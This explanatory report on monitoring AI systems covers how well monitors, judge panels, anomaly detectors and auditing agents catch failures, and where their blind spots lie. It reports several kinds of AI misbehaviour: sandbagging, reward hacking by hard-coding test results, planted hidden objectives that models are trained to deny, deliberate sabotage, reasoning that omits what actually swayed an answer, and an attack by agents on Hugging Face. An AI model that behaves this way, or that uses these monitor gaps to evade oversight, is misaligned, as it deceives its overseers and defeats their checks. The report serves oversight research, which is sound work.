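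Better detection would have helped much more than better repairs. In runs with harmful changes, keeping the programs' own checks but replacing Codex with a hypothetical perfect repairer added 1 percentage point of value in Seaquest and 3 in the server task. Replacing the checks with the general monitor added 35 and 28 points. These estimates allow only one session per run, which penalises a monitor that raises a false alarm early. Without that penalty, the general monitor's gain in Seaquest falls to 21 points.

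### Asking for more coverage

The researchers also asked Codex to write a separate monitor for each Seaquest program after it had finished the program. With a plain request, these monitors missed 25% of the failures and raised alarms in 0.8% of unchanged episodes. When Codex was told to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

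A monitor that checks many ranges will flag most normal episodes unless each range is very wide. Suppose it checks 1,000 independent quantities, and each falls outside its recorded range in 0.5% of normal episodes. At least one quantity will then be out of range in 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, of normal episodes.

Cao and colleagues then told Codex to keep only the ranges that also held in normal episodes it had set aside, and to finish only when at least four of those episodes raised no alarm. The false-alarm rate barely changed, ending at 99.6%, even though every monitor had passed its final test on Codex's own recordings, typically six episodes. Six episodes are too few to establish the limits of hundreds of quantities, and repeatedly adjusting a monitor until it passes probably fits it to those particular recordings.

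Examples of failure helped a little. When Codex received up to three recordings of its own program failing, its monitors missed 19% of the failures under unseen changes, compared with 28% without the examples. These figures include reruns of three sessions that had broken down. The researchers had specified in advance that a broken session would count as a monitor that never raises an alarm. Under that rule, the improvement shrinks to 4 percentage points and could be due to chance.

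Some teams accept many alarms and sort them. Boston and colleagues' monitors produced 10,453 findings about a system that reviews accounting documents. The team used fixed rules to rank the findings by severity, sending 243 to people and the rest to automatic tracking, which cut the reading by a factor of 43. But the findings were the same whether or not a document contained a planted error, so the sorting saved labour without making the monitors better at finding errors.

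### Telling the author what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions included a request for checks but did not mention that the program would later run alone. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that nobody would be watching, that the game might change, and that the author would be called back for repairs only if a check failed. They also warned that an alarm in the unchanged game would be a wasted call.

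With this paragraph, the checks in 16 new Codex programs missed 6% of the failures, compared with 69% in 16 programs written under the standard instructions. False alarms in unchanged episodes rose from 6% to 10%.

All 16 of the better-informed programs checked that rescues kept happening within a set time, and none of the others did. Without these progress checks, the informed programs would have missed 70% of their failures. Codex had therefore added an outcome check to much the same checks on movement, pickup and oxygen as before. For a third group of programs, Codex could also try its checks against sample changes. Those programs missed 17% of failures, so practice brought no visible benefit.

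In AppWorld, the standard instructions already said that the program would run alone and that a failed check would raise an alarm. Adding a similar paragraph still reduced the miss rate from 95% to 0%. The 0% is based on 122 failures, but only eight different changes caused them, so the 95% confidence interval extends to 37%. However, the programs written with this paragraph were almost three times as long, and their reports were correct on 96% of ordinary days instead of 100%.

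The researchers had predicted in writing that Codex would still miss at least 30% of the failures in Seaquest and half in AppWorld. Both predictions were wrong, so at least they did not set out to find this result.

Three open models gained little or nothing from the same paragraph in AppWorld.

| Author of the checks | Missed under standard instructions | Missed with the purpose explained |
|---|---|---|
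| Codex | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

The 51% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 is misleading, because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day, including days when nothing had changed. Explaining the purpose seems to help only if the program's author can work out which checks that purpose requires. Cao and colleagues tried explaining it in only two of the five tasks, and they did not test selecting programs by how well their checks detect failures.

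### Comparing answers that should agree

An AppWorld program can't read its own success, so the informed Codex programs could not use a progress check there. Instead, they obtained the same information in more than one way and compared the results. One check requested a filtered list from the service, then fetched the whole list, filtered it and confirmed that the two filtered lists matched. Others compared the entries in a list with the detailed records, or confirmed that the pages of a long list did not overlap.

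Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It states how the outputs for two or more related inputs should compare, so a tester can use it without knowing the correct output for any of them. For example, the shortest route from A to B along two-way streets must be as long as the shortest route from B to A, so a route planner that gives 12 km one way and 14 km the other has made at least one mistake. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of a 1998 report that introduced this kind of testing, recommends deriving new test cases from tests that have apparently succeeded, and says the method also works on software already in use.

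A metamorphic relation resembles the residual for the three water meters and has a similar blind set. If the planner ignores a bridge, it may give 14 km in both directions when the true distance is 12 km, and the check passes because the two answers agree. Cross-checks in AppWorld have the same limitation. If the service altered a payment in both the list and the detailed record, comparing them would not detect the change.

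The choice of relation also determines how many false alarms a check raises. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a weak relation misses failures, while one that is too strict flags correct behaviour. If a tester rewords a question and requires the model to answer in the same words, many good answers will fail. If the tester requires only that both answers be in English, almost every wrong answer will pass. Language models can now propose relations, but the survey warns that some plausible-sounding ones are logically invalid.

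False alarms of this kind disappear in fields where a tester can prove the relation. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) applies this approach to optimisation, in which a program looks for the best plan within given limits. If a factory receives more steel and nothing else changes, its highest achievable profit can't fall, because the old plan is still possible, so a model that reports a lower profit must contain an error. Some errors still satisfy every relation, and the paper derives limits on what such tests can detect.

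For ordinary language tasks, testers must rely on less certain relations. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports 191 relations found in a search of 1,024 papers. The researchers turned 36 of them into about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and HERMES-2, which newer models have long since surpassed. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. A high failure rate may reflect a weak model or an invalid relation. The 18% also leaves out wrong answers that satisfied the relation, so it doesn't measure coverage.

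### Giving a monitor the underlying evidence

When an AI agent works for hours, the evidence of a failure may already be in the log, but a monitor has to find it among thousands of other entries. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as monitors of such work.

In one of their tests, the researchers took 100 software projects and made five changes to each that contradicted its documentation. A change might make a scoring program accept answers that mean roughly the same as the correct one when the documentation requires an exact match. Every project still passed its existing tests, so a monitor that checked only the test results would have detected nothing wrong. For each change, the researchers wrote a new test that failed, which confirmed that the change was real.

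The models read the code either directly or with the help of what Sun and colleagues call an evidence-grounded behaviour graph. An ordinary program builds the graph without using a language model. It groups pieces of code by what they do, links related groups, and picks out those that match the documentation, keeping references to the original lines. With the graph, the eight models' average score for locating the altered code rose from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1, but their average score for understanding how the behaviour had changed rose only from 0.41 to 0.44.

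The models could draw on the code in both conditions, so the graph helped them search material they already had, whereas giving a judge a missing source document supplies new material. Better organisation should help most when there is a lot to read. In a second test, on records of real programming sessions, three models reading the raw record found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of cases but only 42% of the longest third. The graph added 11 percentage points in the longest third. Selection can remove something that matters, so Sun and colleagues let the monitor check its findings against the original text.

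They also added the graph to Codex and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one task, a check of the connection to an outside service had passed by reusing a stored response, without contacting the service. Codex reported this problem only when it had both the graph and the accompanying review instructions. These five selected cases illustrate the method but can't show how often it would help.

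Organising a log doesn't help if the log lacks the deciding fact. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied AI agents that handle airline and retail customers in a simulation. Whether a run succeeded depends on the final state of a database, such as whether a booking has changed. The transcript may not reveal this, because a successful conversation and a failed one can both end with the same polite transfer to a human. A language model that read the transcripts called 99% of the runs failures. The probability of failure it assigned was higher for a failed run than for a successful one only 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

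The test used one judge with one set of instructions, so a better judge might do somewhat better. Another detector compared the agent's internal activity with that in successful runs and ranked such pairs correctly 79% of the time. This fell to 62% when no tool error revealed the failure.

Even the better detector would produce mostly false alarms where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif set its threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs. If 1 run in 100 fails, the detector flags about 10 successful runs for each failure, even if it catches every failure. They therefore recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first. An operator who can query the database has a more direct check if someone can specify the correct final record.

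## Do several different monitors cover each other's gaps?

An operator who can't improve a monitor can add a second one. How much this helps depends on how often both monitors miss the same failure, and the operator can't calculate that from their separate miss rates alone.

### Joint miss rates

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that 5% of all failures lie in a dimension that neither monitor observes. Both monitors miss all of these. Each also misses another 5% of all failures, which fall among the remaining 95%, so its miss rate there is 5/95, or about 5.3%. If those other misses are independent, the joint miss rate is:

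0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

| Monitors of the same kind | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, with a shared 5% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

The third monitor hardly helps. A much worse monitor of a different kind would help more. If it missed half of all failures, independently of the first two monitors, the joint miss rate would fall from 5.3% to 2.6%.

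For two monitors with the same miss rate m, the general formula is:

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors always miss the same failures. In the example with the shared gap, ρ is 0.47. Small correlations matter most when each monitor misses few failures. If each misses 1% of failures and ρ is only 0.1, about 0.11% of failures get past both, which is about 11 times the 0.01% expected if the misses were independent.

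An engineer can estimate how often two monitors both miss a failure by running them on the same planted failures. If each misses 20 out of 200 and 11 of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, whereas multiplying the two 10% miss rates would give 1%. Capture–recapture can't replace this test because it assumes the monitors are independent.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, a system runs several of these versions side by side and takes the majority answer. Comparing the versions also works as a monitor, since a disagreement means at least one is wrong. The Airbus A310's flap controls ran two such versions and disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

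Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each also had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

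Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

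About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. They had made the same mistake about geometry, and no ambiguity in the specification caused it.

Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which several programs failed, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. A monitor that compares the programs' answers would still detect a failure when the wrong answers differ, so it would miss fewer failures than the count suggests. The programs were also short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. Supporters of the method still criticised the study, and Knight and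 Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Hard cases and different methods

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that failures can coincide simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if no two programmers share a misconception.

The argument applies equally to monitors. Suppose 90% of failures are easy to detect, and each monitor misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each monitor misses 55% of those. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. Even if the two monitors' misses are independent for every individual failure, both miss:

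0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

Let θ be the chance that a monitor built in a certain way misses a given failure. One such monitor misses a share E[θ] of failures, the average of θ. Two such monitors both miss a share E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² plus the variance of θ. Because variance is never negative, their joint miss rate is at least the product of their individual miss rates, with equality only if every failure is equally hard to detect.

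This model describes teams with a free hand, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised it to teams that must use different methods. What is hard for one method may then be easy for the other. Suppose the second monitor misses only 1% of the hard failures but 11% of the easy ones, which again comes to 10% overall. Both monitors now miss:

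0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.55%

With two different methods, the variance in the earlier formula becomes a covariance between the methods' difficulties. When this covariance is negative, the methods fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* proves a similar result for hardware. Both results show what is possible in theory. A designer still has to find a second method that does well where the first does badly, and someone has to act when the two disagree. Perkin-Elmer's staff did not act on such a disagreement when testing the Hubble mirror.

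### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Now that language models write code cheaply, people are experimenting with the idea again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also use panels of models as judges. Both depend on different models making different mistakes.

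*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. It measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree just by being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but these shared errors still make a second opinion less useful.

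When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different errors.

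More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation hardly changed after adjusting for how difficult smaller models found each pair, though this measure of difficulty might miss what the leading models find hard.

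Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, it is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one.

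Some of those 51 may not be real errors. Kohli counted as correct whichever answer most of 100 people chose, and he deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The effective number also describes how much an average over the judges varies, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of their vote.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge that would have made the same mistake as the model it assesses is likely to overlook it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this effect with a score for how similar two models are:

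similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of ten-option questions would agree 81.1% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or 0.47.

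Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions, both as multiple choice and in free-form text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

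Across all models, a judge's marks correlated strongly with the judged model's similarity to the judge (0.84 on average). Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve high marks. Controlling for accuracy still left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Excluding a model from judging its own answers therefore removes only part of the bias. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

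### Adding a weaker but different judge

Hossain and colleagues also tried mixing strong and weak judges. The leading models' errors had a correlation of about 0.4 with each other, but only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

The formula for joint misses, extended to unequal error rates, shows why this can help. The six leading judges were wrong on 11% of pairs on average, and the small ones on 34%. Two leading judges would both be wrong about 5.5% of the time, and a leading judge and a small one about 4.8%, so the small judge is a slightly better second judge even though it is wrong three times as often.

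Majority voting doesn't always preserve this gain. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel of 11 reached 91.5%, compared with 90.0% for the six leading judges, but a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On a separate set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did best.

If only one judge correctly flags an answer, a majority vote discards its warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A monitor could keep the lone correct warning by raising an alarm whenever any judge flags an answer, but it would also raise every judge's false alarms. If 15 judges each wrongly flagged 2% of good answers, independently, the monitor would raise a false alarm on 26% of good answers.

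### What each view of an AI system leaves out

All these panels gave their judges the same material, so no judge could observe a failure that was absent from it. Giving monitors different material is a form of Littlewood and Miller's forced diversity. An AI agent can be monitored through at least five views, each with its own gap.

| What the monitor receives | A failure that leaves no trace in it |
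|---|---|
| Final outputs | An agent deletes files it should have kept, then gives a correct answer that doesn't mention them. |
| Actions and logs | An agent does poor work on purpose, in the same steps as an honest mistake. |
| Written reasoning | A patient's opinion sways a medical answer, but the reasoning mentions only the symptoms. |
| Internal activations | A database returns an outdated price, and the model processes it just as it would a correct one. |
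| Effects in the world | An agent tries to delete a backup but lacks permission, so nothing changes. |

Internal activations are the numbers that a model computes as it works. They must contain everything that influences its answer, including influences that its reasoning omits, but a detector picks up only the patterns it can recognise. They also can't reveal a fact that never reached the model. Effects are the closest of the five to the harm, but they may appear too late to prevent it.

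### Written reasoning and actions

The best current evidence on combining these views covers reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra worked on a range of tasks and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about each run, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. The monitor received the task with only the written reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or all of these. Its score combined how often it recognised the behaviour in question with how often it correctly reported that the behaviour was absent.

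On average, monitors that saw the agents' reasoning, alone or with everything else, did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions. OpenAI explains that highly destructive actions are usually easy to recognise without the reasoning, while subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest error unless the monitor knows the reasons behind it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also found reasoning useful when he led an inquiry into a July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he wrote that the inquiry would have been greatly hampered without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

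A model's reasoning is becoming less informative to monitors. OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol" and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. A less readable model may still misbehave less often, but outsiders are less able to check whether it does.

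Most of the decline comes from Astra's reasoning being shorter and sometimes empty. When Astra reasoned at greater length, its reasoning was nearly as informative as its predecessor's in several tests. OpenAI also found that Astra could complete many more tasks with reasoning switched off than earlier models could. OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting, but the result means that more of Astra's work could go wrong without any written reasoning to examine. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that a newer model's reasoning is even less dependable in some tests.

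Monitors that received only Astra's actions and outputs scored higher than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this was an artefact of the tests, but one case shows how monitoring reasoning and monitoring outputs can complement each other. When a patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers to health questions, its reasoning tended to give grounds that looked independent of that opinion, even at length, but its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's had. In another test, about permission to act, the user sometimes gave approval in a later message that a monitor of the reasoning never received.

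The gain from the actions did not make up for the loss in the reasoning. Monitors given everything also scored lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. These scores don't measure how often a reasoning monitor and an action monitor miss the same runs, which an operator would need to know before running them separately.

There is less evidence on monitoring internal activations. Naagarajan and Streif's detector, which used activations, did better than their judge, which read transcripts. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to monitoring a model's reasoning.

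An operator with several views must also decide whether to give them all to one monitor. Suppose an agent writes that it will test a change on a copy of a database, then runs the command on the live one, which it also has permission to use. The plan is sensible and the command is authorised, so a monitor that sees only the plan and another that sees only the command would each report no problem. Only a monitor that receives both can detect the mismatch, and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra does combine them. But a single monitor has a single decision rule, so one error of judgement can make it miss a failure despite having every view. If judging agents resembles judging pairs of answers, a second monitor built on another leading model would often make the same error.

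## Can a monitor find failures that nobody has named in advance?

Someone had to choose the questions that OpenAI's monitor answered about Astra, as with the outcome that an outcome check measures. Other methods start without a list of failures and either search for anything unusual or show the system's behaviour to a reader who decides what looks wrong.

### Scoring departures from normal

An anomaly detector learns from records of normal operation and scores each new record by how far it departs from them. Suppose an AI agent issues refunds for a shop. On normal days it issues 50 refunds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the average refund is $20, with a standard deviation of $2. For each day, the detector measures how many standard deviations each of the two figures is from its normal average, squares the results and adds them. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 9.2, the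 99% threshold from the earlier joint test of two variables.

| Day | Refunds | Average refund | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary day | 53 | $21 | 0.6 | no |
| day after a big sale | 80 | $20 | 36 | yes |
| refunds go to the wrong customers | 50 | $20 | 0 | no |

The failure gets the lowest possible score, while the harmless busy day sets off the alarm, much as harmless changes set off Cao and colleagues' general monitor. It would help to add a third feature, the share of refunds that go back to the card that paid. If that share is normally 98%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a day at 60% adds 38² = 1,444 to the score. But an engineer who adds that feature has already thought of misdirected refunds, at least roughly.

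The choice of features affects which cases a detector flags, even when each option carries the same information. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm. Each cube's side determines its volume, and vice versa. A detector that flags sparsely populated regions finds none if it measures sides. If it measures volumes, half of the cubes lie between 1 and 8 cm³ and the other half between 8 and 27 cm³, so the large cubes are spread more thinly and look unusual.

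Adding many features also makes a fault in any one of them harder to detect. With d independent features, the score on normal days averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d). A fault that shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations adds about 16 to the score. That is 8 times the score's normal standard deviation with 2 features, but only about a third of it with 1,000, which is too little to notice.

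### When novelty can be learned

Machine-learning researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection. A detector trains only on normal examples and must then recognise examples from a source it has never encountered. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm, as it receives more normal examples, approaches the best achievable error rate for every combination of normal and abnormal sources within a stated range.

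If the range includes every possible combination of normal and abnormal data, the problem isn't learnable, because normal and abnormal examples may overlap. Detection can fail even without overlap. For example, if a machine's normal temperature readings have so far been between 20 and 22 °C or between 24 and 26 °C, a reading of 23 °C could be a fault or a normal condition that hasn't come up yet, and the past readings aren't enough to tell which.

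Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. For a common type of neural network, when normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap, the condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite, as with the greenhouse's 16 states. After enough normal examples, the detector has seen almost every normal input it is likely to meet and can flag the rest. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, reach the same conclusion for a second measure of success, how reliably a detector ranks normal examples above abnormal ones.

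Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that nobody needs to know in advance how many examples will be enough. Even under this definition, detection isn't always learnable when normal and abnormal examples don't overlap. But it is learnable if every abnormal example differs from every normal one by more than a known distance, say 0.5 °C. A detector can then accept any reading within 0.5 °C of a recorded normal one and flag everything else. This rule never misses a failure, and its false alarms become rarer as normal records accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work well in practice because real data often have properties like this.

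But the rule measures distance between recorded features. The day of misdirected refunds can match a normal day exactly on both original features, so its distance is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. The same is true of fraud that leaves a bank's input data unchanged.

### Sorting real conversations

To learn how people use an AI model, a developer can group conversations without choosing the groups in advance. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A language model extracts chosen "facets" of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user set. The system converts one facet into a list of numbers and groups conversations whose numbers are close together. Another model describes each group, and a person explores the results on a map, which can also show facets such as the language or the number of turns.

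Grouping conversations by a facet, such as the user's task, can reveal a use that nobody expected. It is less suited to finding wrong answers, because a correct tax calculation and an incorrect one belong in the same group if the facet is the task. A person might still notice that conversations in one group are unusually long and read further to find out why.

Privacy protection also removes rare cases. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such a system, Clio discards groups that contain few conversations, for example fewer than 50. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of one million contains about 10 cases. Even if all 10 formed their own group, Clio would discard that group. OpenAI's later audit of about 700,000 conversations looked for misbehaviour directly, so it depended less on the choice of topic groups.

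### Agents that audit models

Usage records contain only situations that have already occurred, but an auditing agent can create new ones. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the environment, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. People usually give the auditor short "seed" instructions on what to explore.

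The results depend heavily on what information the auditor is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, in this case cheating on impossible tasks. They tested four pairs of auditor and target, with about 20 conversations per pair in each condition. When the auditor could also read records of the target's behaviour on a related test, the reward-hacking score rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

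Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test. The abstract probably helped by explaining what this kind of cheating looks like. Giving the auditor a real program as inspiration lowered the score in two of the combinations, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. The increase from the records did not recur when Slater and colleagues framed reward hacking differently.

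The auditors in this experiment had a description of the behaviour they were looking for, and their findings still varied widely. A low score from an open-ended search is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. One auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not run most of the tests of harmful compliance because a safety filter blocked its requests.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can test an audit by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. When Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, three of four human teams found the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

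Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that attempted the same task. The agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use tools that read its internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar cases.

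Another of its agents searched broadly for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent was given a description of a behaviour and only had to build a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The agents' tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the third agent didn't have to think of the right behaviour, which is the hardest step.

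Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so a successful run could still give a developer nine wrong guesses.

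| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| chat and a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| chat and a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Petri's transcripts helped the agent recognise some behaviours but made it worse at recognising others. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, up from 17 without them, but recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The standard seeds concentrated on high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the transcripts explored much less on their own.

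Agents sometimes missed a failure even when their tools gave them evidence of it. One model became more and more enthusiastic over a conversation. The summaries of Petri's transcripts described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of such problems, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles.

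Human auditors can fail too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. It classified only one model correctly, and two once it could train them.

A later exercise at Anthropic went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher given two hours with the results classified all five models correctly.

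The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but these did not stand out in the averages or appear in the summary. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The harmless models also behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released ones, which made the averages less informative. All three saboteurs would have stood out when compared with a released model.

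### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw gives researchers a known answer, but it may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to detect. But they also trained their models to deny the behaviour, and a natural flaw may not be concealed in this way.

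The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models' behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which group better resembles a future model with a flaw that arose naturally.

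In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took three tools that read a model's internal activity and had helped auditors find planted behaviours, and tested them on behaviours that had arisen naturally. A second AI model read a conversation and predicted whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour, but none of the tools improved its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it looks out of place. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, and the tools rarely revealed which part caused it.

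This result suggests that we can't assume a tool that succeeds with planted flaws will also succeed with natural ones. It doesn't prove that natural flaws are harder to discover, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a flaw.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers who know one version of a model well can focus their review of the next version on what has changed. One method for this is a crosscoder, which learns a single set of internal features from the activity of both models. A feature that matters in only one of them may correspond to a new behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that comparisons of this general kind have helped explain how training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly.

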